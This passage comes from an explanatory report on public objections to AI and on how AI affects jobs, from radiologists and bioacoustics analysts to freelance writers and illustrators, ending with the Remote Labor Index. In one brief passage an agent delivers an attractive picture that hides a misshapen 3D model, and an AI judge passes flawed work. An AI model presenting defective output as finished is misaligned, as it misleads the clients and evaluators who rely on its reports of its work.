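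This result could mean that moral opponents object to AI as a whole, which would be evidence against the everyday distinction. It could also reflect a general attitude to generative AI, since three of the four applications are plainly generative and legal AI often is. To find out whether the objection extends further, the researchers would need to include mammogram readers or bird recognisers.

The researchers interpret the refusal to weigh benefits as a sign that people are following a moral intuition and adding reasons afterwards. Some opponents no doubt reason like that. But a person who thinks a company trained its image generator on stolen work has no reason to change their mind because the pictures are useful, just as a lower price doesn't make it all right to buy a stolen bicycle. Someone with a considered principle and someone with a gut reaction can give the same answer to the survey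 question. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, one of the researchers, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), accepts that moral opposition to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is.

The findings are compatible with Friis and Riley's. Those who moralise AI are a minority, so they can remain opposed while majority support for automating most occupations still depends on how well AI performs.

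### Energy use

Concern about energy seems to separate generative AI from classifiers more clearly. *Power Hungry Processing* (2024), by Luccioni and two colleagues, measured the electricity that dozens of openly available models used for different tasks. On average, classifying an image took 0.007 watt-hours, generating text took 0.047, and generating an image took 2.9, about 400 times as much as classifying one. Most of these models were small by today's standards. In August 2025 Google put the median text request to its chatbot Gemini at 0.24 watt-hours, about what a 10-watt bulb uses in a minute and a half.

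A typical request is becoming a poor guide to energy use, however, because AI agents may carry out many steps to answer one question. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that replacing Google's 13.7 billion daily searches with searches by agents would take 200 gigawatts, nearly half the average load on the American grid. That works out at 350 watt-hours per search, over 1,400 times Google's figure for a typical Gemini request. Such a service isn't inevitable, but the range shows that energy use can't be estimated well from the number of queries alone.

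Classifiers can also run far more often. A month of continuous forest recording contains 518,400 five-second clips. If each clip took as much energy as classifying an image, processing them all would use about 3.6 kilowatt-hours, about the same as 15,000 typical Gemini requests. That is only about half a day's electricity for a British household.

iNaturalist's members had reason to ask about the energy its planned tool would use, but the answer depends heavily on how the tool works. At Google's rate, generating and storing one explanation for each of the more than half a million species observed on the site would take about 120 kilowatt-hours. Writing a fresh explanation for each of its 250 million observations would take 60,000 kilowatt-hours, enough for about 22 British households for a year. Neither figure includes training the model.

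Luccioni and LaCroix make a stronger version of the complaint. They argue that the models most useful for monitoring wildlife and studying the climate are mostly non-generative and orders of magnitude smaller than those from the leading AI companies. When technology executives promise that "AI" will help to solve climate change, they use the achievements of small models to justify building data centres for large ones. This is a fair objection to the executives' argument, and a good reason to distinguish between the two kinds of model. But the division is one of scale. GenCast is generative, and it may well save energy because the physics-based forecasts it competes with run on supercomputers.

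### Data centres

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of American adults opposed new data centres in their area in June and July 2026, up from 49 per cent in February and March. Only 14 per cent favoured them. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed them, as did 70 per cent of adults under 30.

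Over the same months, views of AI hardly changed, with 39 per cent expecting it to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. The people who used AI most were much less likely to expect a negative effect than those who never used it (29 per cent against 54), but they were nearly as likely to oppose local data centres (60 per cent against 64). Some people evidently like tools such as ChatGPT but still don't want a data centre nearby.

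Residents often give specific reasons for objecting. Luccioni and LaCroix describe protests and legal action over pollution from the gas turbines at Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Developers install such generators on site because connecting to the grid can take years. Residents would have the same complaints if the computers were training a weather model. Large language models are driving much of the current construction, so generative AI gets much of the blame, but a local campaign can't block one kind of computing and allow another.

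Some protesters object to AI in general. Luccioni and LaCroix report that vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and that placards at protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that such undirected anger helps AI companies by presenting AI as a single powerful thing rather than as products that particular companies chose to build. The benefit to companies is doubtful, given that several governments have paused data centre construction, but undirected anger does make it harder to know what would satisfy the protesters.

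### False and low-quality content

The iNaturalist members who worried about accuracy already used a classifier that makes mistakes. If it labels a lump of foam as a fungus, other members can see the photograph and outvote it. An AI-generated explanation is harder to correct because it may give a wrong reason for the right species. A beginner who learns that reason will repeat it in later identifications, and if those enter the training data, the mistake could affect the classifier too.

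A wrong fraud score is as false as a chatbot's error and can do far more harm, but only generative models can fill the places where people read, look and listen. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that 35 per cent of new websites are AI-generated or written with AI's help. People who have never used a chatbot still have to sort through these sites. In the Annenberg survey, people who expected AI to harm the accuracy of online news and information outnumbered those who expected it to help by 39 percentage points. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas where more people expected benefit than harm, by 41 points.

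This objection comes closest to matching the everyday distinction. A bird recogniser can't fill a search page with bad articles, and AlphaFold 3's output goes to people who asked for it. But the objection is to what people publish and how much, so it doesn't apply to uses of a generative model where nothing is published, such as asking a chatbot to explain a tax form.

The large volume of generated text has also led to harm from task-specific models. Publishers and readers who suspect that a book is machine-written may run it through a detector, which is usually a classifier and may wrongly support their suspicion. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, early studies found such detectors biased against non-native speakers, and OpenAI withdrew its own because it was so inaccurate. They add that authors have lost book deals over suspected AI use, and that these accusations have fallen disproportionately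 on Black and other non-white writers.

Better AI may resolve objections about quality. In October 2026, the first fully AI-generated feature film to reach cinemas, made in China, failed at the box office despite high expectations. One film can't show whether audiences objected to the use of AI or just disliked the film. If they just disliked the film, a better one might succeed. But some viewers will want to know that a person made what they are watching, and for them a flawless imitation could be worse than a flawed one.

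### Features people cannot switch off

In the iNaturalist thread, one member blamed the anger on technology companies that add generative AI to every app and website. This member used the free version of Adobe Acrobat just to read documents on a ten-year-old computer. Adobe then added AI features that weren't available in the free version, and the program became too slow to use. The complaint doesn't involve lost jobs or stolen drawings, and iNaturalist wasn't at fault, but it helps explain why members expected the worst.

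King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of British adults think it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to, and that 42 per cent say they deliberately limit how much they use it. The polling company Deltapoll questioned 2,055 adults in June 2026 for the survey, which Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues commissioned (*AI*, 2026). The most common reason for limiting use was concern about privacy, security and rules on data (29 per cent), followed by a preference for working in the same way as before (22 per cent). Neither reason is about losing a job, although workers who prefer their present methods may also suspect that the new ones will lead to job losses.

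Some people who limit their use of AI are positive about it and able to use it. Members of Generation Z, the youngest adults, were more likely than older groups both to use AI regularly and to limit their use. That makes sense if they are deciding case by case, much as the academics in Downes and colleagues' study do with lectures.

Generative and task-specific systems both raise privacy objections. A chatbot may receive a user's medical worries, while a hospital's scan reader receives the scan itself, and facial recognition works on people who never agreed to it. Both kinds can also lack an off switch, and task-specific systems such as fraud scoring and police cameras are among the hardest to escape. But people notice generative features more often, and companies promote them more openly. A person may pass through a dozen automated checks in a day without noticing, but a button offering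 to rewrite an email appears every time they start one.

The remedies differ as well. Adobe could settle the complaint about Acrobat by adding a setting that removes the AI features. A benefits office can't let claimants opt out of automated checks without defeating much of the purpose of checking claims, so claimants need other protections, such as a person who reviews the decision and a way to appeal.

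## When a model replaces workers and when it adds to what they can do

People who fear for their jobs want to know whether a machine that takes over one of their tasks will leave them with less to do. Often it doesn't, and economists have a fairly simple explanation for this.

### Volume of work and time per unit

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks done by either people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, people lose that work (the displacement effect). Two things can counter this loss. The product may become cheaper, so customers buy more of it and employers need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). New tasks may also appear that people do better than machines, such as checking the machine's output.

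These gains may not make up for the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute three decades of slower employment growth in the United States to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. They are particularly wary of "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace a worker but don't make the product much cheaper.

For a single occupation, the arithmetic comes down to

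H = V × h,

where H is the total hours of human work, V is the volume of work and h is the human time each unit takes. If a task takes up a share *s* of that time, and a machine cuts the time spent on it by a share *r*, each unit now takes h(1 − *sr*). Total hours recover only if the volume grows to 1 ÷ (1 − *sr*) times what it was.

Suppose a radiologist spends half of each week reading scans, and AI cuts that reading time by 44 per cent. The 44 per cent comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening, but the half is an invented figure. The time per case falls by 0.5 × 0.44, or 22 per cent, so cases that used to take 100 hours now take 78. Total hours return to 100 if the number of cases rises by about 28 per cent, because 100 ÷ 78 is about 1.28.

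Now suppose that clients who used to commission 100 illustrations generate 30 of them themselves. This figure is invented too, and measured losses among illustrators may be larger or smaller. Each of the 70 remaining commissions still takes an illustrator as long as before, so to restore illustrators' hours, commissions would have to grow by about 43 per cent, from 70 back to 100.

Whether the number of scans rises by 28 per cent depends partly on how much cheaper they become. If the radiologist's time makes up half the price of a scan (another invented figure), a 22 per cent saving in time lowers the price by 11 per cent at most. To reach 28 per cent, the number of scans would then have to rise by about 2.6 per cent for every 1 per cent cut in price. Few patients with insurance would have an extra scan because it cost 11 per cent less. Most of the growth would have to come from something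 else, such as an ageing population.

The illustrators are in a worse position than the gap between 28 and 43 per cent suggests. A cheaper scan still takes some of a radiologist's time, so every additional scan brings in work, whereas clients can generate pictures without an illustrator. If clients wanted 200 pictures instead of 100 and generated 130 of them, the illustrators' commissions would fall from 100 to 70 even though demand had doubled.

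Whether AI replaces workers or adds to what they can do depends only partly on how exposed their jobs are to it. It also depends on how much demand grows as the cost of the work falls, whether a person has to sign off on the result, and whether customers can use the AI directly.

### The Swedish screening trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The program therefore automated many of the second readings and augmented the remaining readings.

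| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening was better at detecting cancer, without more false alarms. The ratio of the two groups' rates of cancer diagnosed between screenings was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance. But the trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 per cent worse on this measure, and it did show that.

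Interim results showed a 44 per cent cut in workload (46,345 readings against 83,231, according to The Engineer), and the full trial confirmed it. Radiologists made about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the cut could hardly have been much more than 50 per cent, however good the software was.

A large percentage of readings can be a small amount of work. A radiologist reads about 50 screening mammograms an hour, according to The Engineer, and the researchers estimated that AI saved about five months of one radiologist's time for roughly 40,000 women. England screens around two million women a year, so scaling up the Swedish figure gives a saving of about 250 months a year, or 21 full-time radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes breast radiologists as in short supply. A saving of that size would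 help a screening service that can't fill its posts, but it would not put a profession out of work.

Counting readings may also overstate the time saved. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography program on 115,973 British mammograms and simulated using it in place of the second reader. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32 per cent rather than by half, presumably because people still had to settle the cases where the program and the first reader disagreed. If the worked example used 32 per cent instead of 44, the number of cases would have to rise by 19 per cent rather than 28.

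### Radiologists since Hinton's prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down, and said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most.

The ten years are over, and the United States has more radiologists than it had then. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an estimate by the economist Christoph Herpfer that their number has grown by about 10 per cent in a decade. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports a rise of 12 per cent between 2010 and 2022, while training positions grew by 33 per cent. Hospitals have not followed Hinton's advice to stop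 training radiologists. Gans's *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* reports that they offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025.

Radiologists' pay has risen too, which is not what we would expect if their work were disappearing. Doximity, an online network for doctors, put their average pay at $495,451 in 2021 (AuntMinnie, *Radiologists among top 10 highest paid medical specialists in 2022*) and $571,749 in 2024 (Radiology Business, *Radiology among 4 specialties seeing greatest year-over-year pay gains*). That is an increase of 15 per cent, while American consumer prices rose by about 16 per cent. Pay outpaced inflation in 2025, when it grew by 6.6 per cent according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. A different survey, by Medscape, found growth of 9 per cent that year and an average of $571,000.

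Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about analysing images, and on that point he was closer to right. In the British study, Google's program caught 54 per cent of the cancers that came to light over 39 months of follow-up, against 44 per cent for the first human reader, and cleared healthy women almost as reliably. The mistake was to infer that software that could read images would replace radiologists, who also advise other doctors, monitor patients and, in some cases, carry out procedures. Herpfer argues that when software speeds up their reading, they spend longer on these other tasks.

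Detection programs can slow radiologists down because someone has to work out which detections are real, as Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). When they do, *r* in the formula is negative.

Meanwhile, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. This is close to the 28 per cent in the worked example, although few radiologists can have saved anything like 22 per cent of their time. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes the growth to AI, which it says made radiologists more effective and so more in demand. AI may explain part of the growth, since some programs have made scans faster and cheaper to produce. But most of it probably comes from older patients, wider insurance coverage, and what Radiology Business'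 *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology* calls defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The growth also reached people who take scans rather than read them. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the San Francisco Bay Area's shortage of radiologic technologists at about 600, in a workforce of 2,920. A program that reads X-rays can't position a patient with a broken hip, so every extra scan needs a technologist. But Jones worries that AI may be taking the routine work that beginners used to learn from. The article gives no figures for this, and its writers run training schemes for such jobs. Still, a profession could lose its entry-level work for some years before its total number of workers fell.

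### Who may sign the report

The law has so far helped protect radiologists from replacement. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. A patient can't bypass the radiologist by using the software directly, as a publisher can bypass an illustrator by using an image generator.

Some hospital managers would like the rules to change. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, said in spring 2026 that he was ready to replace radiologists with AI in some circumstances once regulation allowed it (Radiology Business, *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*). He saw this as a way to save money, because rising demand for scans has made radiologists expensive. The shortage of radiologists protects their jobs but also gives hospitals a reason to look for substitutes.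 The Doctors Council (2026), a union with members in those hospitals, replied that technology should strengthen doctors' judgement, not replace it.

In September 2026 Vara, a company in Berlin, received the first European certification for a program that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Constantin (2026) explains in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that at least one radiologist must still read every other mammogram, and that the certificate covers only organised screening, not patients with symptoms. The company's best-known study tested a different way of using the program, so the evidence for this use is thinner than the certificate might suggest.

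Letting the program report some mammograms by itself removes the limit that held the Swedish saving below 50 per cent. Vara estimates that about 97 per cent of screening mammograms are normal. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the program's confidence score is high enough for it to report 60 in every 100 without a radiologist. When two radiologists read every mammogram, they make 200 readings for 100 women. They would now make between 40 and 80, depending on how many of the remaining mammograms get a second reading, so their workload would fall by 60 to 80 per cent. This could be done with the same software by changing only the rule about who reports the result.

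Long-range forecasts for the profession are sensitive to this kind of change. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* (2025) describes projections that start from 37,482 radiologists who treat Medicare patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage* gives the results: by 2055 there would be 25.7 per cent more radiologists and 16.9 to 26.9 per cent more imaging, so the shortage would persist. But if the time per case fell by 22 per cent, as in the worked example, the imaging of 2055 would take 1 to 9 per cent less of radiologists' time than imaging takes now, and there would be a quarter more radiologists to do it. The forecast of a lasting shortage therefore depends on AI not saving radiologists much time.

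Radiologists could also keep their jobs but lose income. American breast radiologists are now paid mainly by relative value units, which measure how much work a doctor does. Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026) reports that Wendie Berg, a breast imaging specialist, is concerned about this loss of income. If a radiologist is paid per reading and a program cuts their readings by 44 per cent, they lose pay to automation even if no employment statistic records it.

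### Recordings that nobody had time to hear

Hospitals were already paying people to read every scan when AI arrived. In bioacoustics, most recordings had no listener at all.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) records underwater sound around Pacific islands. By 2021 its scientists, working with Google, had more than 187,000 hours of sound from 13 sites, collected over 14 years. A person who listened for eight hours a day, 230 days a year, would need about a century to hear it all. Analysts can go faster by looking at spectrograms instead of listening, but not fast enough to get through a collection of that size.

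The collection contains about nine million 75-second segments, and the researchers trained a neural network to pick out those with humpback whale song. Its average precision was 0.97; a score of 1 would mean it ranked every segment with song above every segment without. Using the network, the researchers confirmed the seasons when humpbacks sing around Hawaii and the Mariana Islands. They also found song at Kingman Reef, only five degrees north of the equator, where scientists had not known that humpbacks sang.

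Experts labelled the first examples, then repeatedly checked segments the network had selected and used the corrections to retrain it. The project gave analysts more work, or at least more interesting work. In the formula, *h* fell almost to zero and V rose from the small fraction of recordings people had managed to study to all of them.

Monitoring the northern spotted owl is a less comfortable example, because people used to do much of the work. For decades, field crews in the forests of the American Pacific Northwest imitated the owls' calls, waited for a reply, and caught and ringed the birds. The monitoring programme now relies largely on automatic recorders. A neural network sorts the recordings, and people check the clips that it flags as possible owls, because a false record of a threatened species could mislead forest managers. In 2021 the developers of one version of the network,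 which recognised 14 species of birds and mammals, reported that this procedure cut human effort by more than 99 per cent.

That figure compares the procedure with people going through every recording, which no agency would have paid for, so it doesn't show that an occupation ended. The crews' work did shrink. Someone still has to carry recorders into the forest and fetch them back, but this doesn't take the same skill as tracking owls at night. It is unclear how many seasonal jobs were lost, and the network was not the only reason for the change, because owls had become so scarce that crews struggled to find enough to study.

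Ecological consultants may have more to lose than either group. In Britain, a builder who wants to convert an old barn may have to pay for a bat survey first. The number of surveys depends on how much people build, and hardly at all on the cost of identifying bat calls. If software identifies the calls, consultants lose those paid hours and few new surveys make up for them. The software could threaten consultants who identify calls as much as image generators threaten illustrators, although the public would probably regard it as a harmless use of machine learning.

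### Narrow machines that cost people their jobs

The best-studied case of displacement is that of industrial robots, which are far narrower in what they can do than any chatbot. They weld, paint and lift, and most of those in factories in the 1990s and 2000s repeated fixed movements without machine learning. The two economists who developed the task-based account compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 in a separate study, published in 2020. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 per cent.

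The outcome was different in Germany, which installed many more robots for its size. Researchers there estimated that each robot reduced manufacturing employment by about two jobs, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Workers already in the factories mostly kept their jobs, though some moved to other tasks. Young people were hurt more, because manufacturers created fewer jobs for them to enter. Jones fears the same pattern in health care, and it would be easy to miss in a count of lay-offs.

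Recognition software can displace people just as directly. In June 2020 the Pennsylvania Turnpike, a toll road, laid off about 500 people, mostly toll collectors, when it made cashless tolling permanent. Cameras photograph the number plates of cars that don't carry an electronic tag, and software reads them. The road's managers had already planned the change, and the pandemic brought it forward. Toll collectors had almost none of the protection that radiologists have. Cameras and software did nearly all of their job, cheaper collection didn't bring more drivers, no law required a person to take the money, and customers could drive past without stopping.

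Whether a machine threatens jobs therefore depends on whether its output can replace the worker's, not on whether it is generative. In radiology, Rad AI sells a generative program that writes the conclusions section of a radiologist's report. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it saves close to an hour a shift, but a radiologist still has to read the scan. Vara's program, which is not generative and only sorts mammograms, can leave the radiologist out.

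Generative models may still threaten more jobs in total. A number-plate reader is useful in only a few occupations, whereas a chatbot can do several different tasks within one job, and call centres, software companies and publishers can all try the same product. Anyone can also use it without asking a professional first. Both features make it easier to replace workers, but they belong to general-purpose products that are open to the public. A generative model like GenCast, which only forecasts the weather, has neither feature.

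## Which creative tasks are being automated

A company that starts using a chatbot to write its product descriptions can stop sending work to its freelance copywriter without dismissing anyone, so the loss won't appear in redundancy figures. Researchers have therefore studied freelance platforms, websites where clients advertise short jobs and workers bid for them. These platforms provide good evidence about short written work, translation and simple pictures, but much less about voices, music and video.

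The last column of this table rates the evidence that people have lost work, not how much work they have lost.

| Task | What models now produce | What people still do | Evidence of lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short commercial copy | Product descriptions, social media posts, basic web pages | Interview people, check facts, decide what a company can claim | Good |
| Translation | Drafts of most texts in widely used languages | Correct drafts, certify legal documents, translate literature | Good |
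| Stock and editorial illustration | Stock pictures, blog illustrations, simple logos | Work through revisions with an art director, illustrate whole books | Good for stock, thin for editorial |
| Concept art | Mood boards and early sketches | Finish designs that modellers and animators can build | Thin |
| Voice work | Audiobooks, training videos, phone menus | Act leading roles, respond to a director | Thin |
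| Background music | Complete tracks for videos, games and shops | Score films scene by scene, perform live | Thin |
| Video | Short clips, simple animated adverts | Film real people and events, select and edit clips | Thin |

### How to measure lost commissions

Counting jobs before and after ChatGPT's release isn't enough to measure AI's effect, because freelance work also rises and falls with the economy. Most studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in work that AI can do with the change over the same period in work that it can't.

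| Adverts per month | Before ChatGPT | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-editing | 1,000 | 780 | 0.78 |
| Video editing | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |

Adverts for copy-editing fell by 22 per cent. But adverts for video editing, which early chatbots couldn't do, fell by 10 per cent. If copy-editing had declined at the same rate, there would have been 900 adverts. The actual number, 780, is 13 per cent lower, and this is the estimated effect of ChatGPT. Researchers usually calculate it with logarithms:

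(ln 780 − ln 1,000) − (ln 450 − ln 500) = −0.143,

and *e* to the power of −0.143 is 0.87, a fall of 13 per cent.

This assumes that without ChatGPT both kinds of work would have changed by the same proportion. Researchers can check whether the two moved together before ChatGPT, but not whether they would have continued to. The method also assumes that AI did not affect video editing, the comparison group. If AI caused the fall in video editing too, the true loss in copy-editing could be the full 22 per cent. If clients instead used their savings on copy-editing to commission more videos, the method would exaggerate the loss.

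### What the platforms show

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, were among the first to apply this method to generative AI, using data from Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms. Their summary for Brookings, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, reports that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers who did copy-editing, proofreading and similar work won about 2 per cent fewer contracts per month and earned about 5 per cent less. The comparison group did work such as data entry and video editing. Losses were about the same for freelancers exposed to the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which came out earlier in 2022. The data covered only six to eight months after each release, and the losses were still growing.

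Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted job adverts instead of contracts and found much larger effects. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, they report that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, adverts for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21 per cent compared with jobs that need more manual work. Image generators reduced adverts for image creation by 17 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, the data consisted of 1.4 million adverts from July 2021 to July 2023, and adverts for writing fell most, by about 30 per cent.

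The gap between 2 and 21 per cent is partly because the two teams counted different things. Many adverts never lead to a hire. A client who was only half-serious about hiring a writer might try ChatGPT first and never post an advert, so writers would lose less work than the drop in adverts suggests. The teams also chose different comparison groups, though both included video work. Neither study can therefore measure losses in video, and repeating them today with the same comparison groups would probably understate losses in other kinds of work.

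Teutloff and colleagues (2025) sorted job adverts by detailed skill instead of broad occupation. Demand for skills that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 per cent relative to unaffected skills. Demand for complementary skills, such as building chatbots, held steady or grew. An average for all "writers" or "programmers" can therefore hide opposite changes in demand for particular skills.

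*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), the longest-running of these studies, looks at how clients choose between freelancers. It followed 49,610 people on Upwork through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang trained a model to predict how much work each person would get, then used Shapley values to measure how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. For example, the model might predict two contracts with no information about a freelancer, four from her record alone, three from her price alone and six from both. Adding her record raises the prediction by two if it comes first and by three if it comes second, so its importance is the average, 2.5. The same calculation gives her price an importance of 1.5.

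After ChatGPT's release, the importance of freelancers' education, experience, ratings and other signs of skill fell by about 7.8 per cent in the categories most exposed to AI, compared with an unexposed category. The importance of price rose by about 1.1 per cent, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. These changes were modest but largest at the end of the period. Demand in exposed categories also fell by about 7 per cent, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). The study leaves out people who closed their accounts before March 2026, who probably include some of those who lost most.

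Recent counts of adverts show bigger falls but have no comparison group. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, cites an analysis by the data company Vollna of more than 2.2 million Upwork adverts from 2025. Adverts for writing fell by 32 per cent and those for translation by 20 per cent. But 11 of the 12 main categories shrank, so Upwork may have been losing business for reasons unrelated to AI.

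### Translation, illustration and concept art

Translators were competing with machines well before ChatGPT. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, economists at Oxford, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Translator employment grew more slowly where people took up Google Translate faster, by about 0.7 percentage points for each extra percentage point of use. They estimated that the country would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs without machine translation.

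That is an estimate of jobs that were never created, so the profession could still have grown. In 2024 the American radio network NPR reported census figures showing that the number of translators and interpreters rose 11 per cent between 2020 and 2023. The profession has survived two decades of free machine translation, although the 11 per cent figure includes people who interpret live speech, for example in courts and hospitals, and starts from a pandemic year.

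The best evidence on stock pictures comes from a marketplace that began to accept AI-generated images. In a 2025 paper, Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam found that the number of pictures for sale there rose sharply and buyers bought more, but artists who didn't use AI left and the number of new pictures made without it fell. Stock artists make pictures before they have a buyer, so they can lose income because their work appears further down the search results, without any client deciding against hiring them.

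Editorial illustration is harder to study because art directors at magazines and publishers usually contact illustrators directly rather than advertising. The 17 per cent fall in adverts for image work is therefore only indirect evidence about editorial illustrators, and most of what is known comes from asking them.

Film and game studios use concept art to decide how characters and places will look before anyone builds or animates them. In a survey of 300 entertainment executives and managers by the consultancy CVL Economics, published in January 2024, three-quarters said that generative AI had supported the elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs in their division. The Animation Guild and the Concept Art Association, which represent some of the affected workers, were among the organisations that commissioned the survey. Managers know about staffing decisions that data from freelance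 platforms would miss, but "supported" could mean anything from replacing a team to speeding up a merger of two posts. Studios were also cutting jobs after a pandemic boom, so many of these losses might have happened anyway.

### Voices, music and video

By spring 2024, Amazon's audiobook company Audible was selling more than 40,000 books read by a synthetic voice. Many were self-published, and their authors could never have paid a narrator. Narrators lost 2,000 bookings if one in 20 of the books would otherwise have had a hired narrator, or 10,000 if one in four would have. Nobody has a reliable figure for that proportion, so the number of synthetic audiobooks is a poor measure of lost work.

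The music streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These made up 34 per cent of new uploads but only about 0.5 per cent of listening, and Deezer considered most of that listening fraudulent, the work of programs that play tracks to collect royalties. So far, generated songs have taken few listeners from musicians on Deezer. But these figures exclude background music, where the threat to musicians is probably greater, because a shop or video producer can generate a track and use it without uploading it to a streaming service.

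Video production can still involve many people when AI generates the footage. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that about 100 people worked on Coca-Cola's AI-generated Christmas advert in 2025, about as many as on a conventional one, and that specialists generated and refined more than 70,000 clips for it. The advert needed no film crew or actors, but people still had to choose and assemble the clips. A small company with lower standards could manage with one person. It would take studies of many productions to show which case is typical.

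### The Remote Labor Index

A fall in adverts shows that clients are buying less, but not whether AI can do the work. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether it can by giving real projects that freelancers have already completed to AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps by themselves. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI introduced the index in October 2025 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025).

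Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 projects, including logos, animated adverts, floor plans, 3D models and sound editing. Half took a professional 11.5 hours or less, and half cost $200 or less. The test excludes work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring. An agent receives the brief and the client's files and must produce the finished work without help. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

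In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or six of the 240. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects, and AI companies have released stronger models since. Part of the improvement came from better conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised their work until it was satisfactory or the budget ran out. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $30 for the first agents.

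The early successes of AI agents were mostly in logos, adverts, sound effects, report writing and separating vocals from recordings. Longer projects were not harder for the agents. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a trained musician can do quickly.

One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was misshapen. Evaluators noticed because they opened the model. The researchers also tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 per cent. A client without the software to open the model might also accept flawed work.

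Illustrators and writers are losing commissions to programs that still fail at most projects. The RLI measures how often an agent can match a professional on a whole project by itself, but clients may settle for less. Suppose freelancers get 100 commissions at $200 each. AI does 16 of them as well as a professional. For another ten, the client accepts worse work from AI because it is nearly free. For 20 more, the client makes a rough version with AI and pays a freelancer $100 to finish it. The freelancers' income falls from $20,000 to $12,800, a loss of 36 per cent, although AI can match them on only 16 per cent of projects. All of these figures except the $200 and the 16 per cent are invented.

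A high score wouldn't necessarily mean that a profession was about to disappear, either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that projects in tests like the RLI are well defined and fairly self-contained. In ordinary commissions, finding out what the client wants can be much of the work. If every attempt used the full $150 and 15.8 per cent succeeded, each acceptable result would cost about $950, nearly five times the price of a typical project. A sensible client would use an agent only for projects it was likely to do well, which is another reason losses may be heavy for logo designers and light for architects.

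### Asking creative workers

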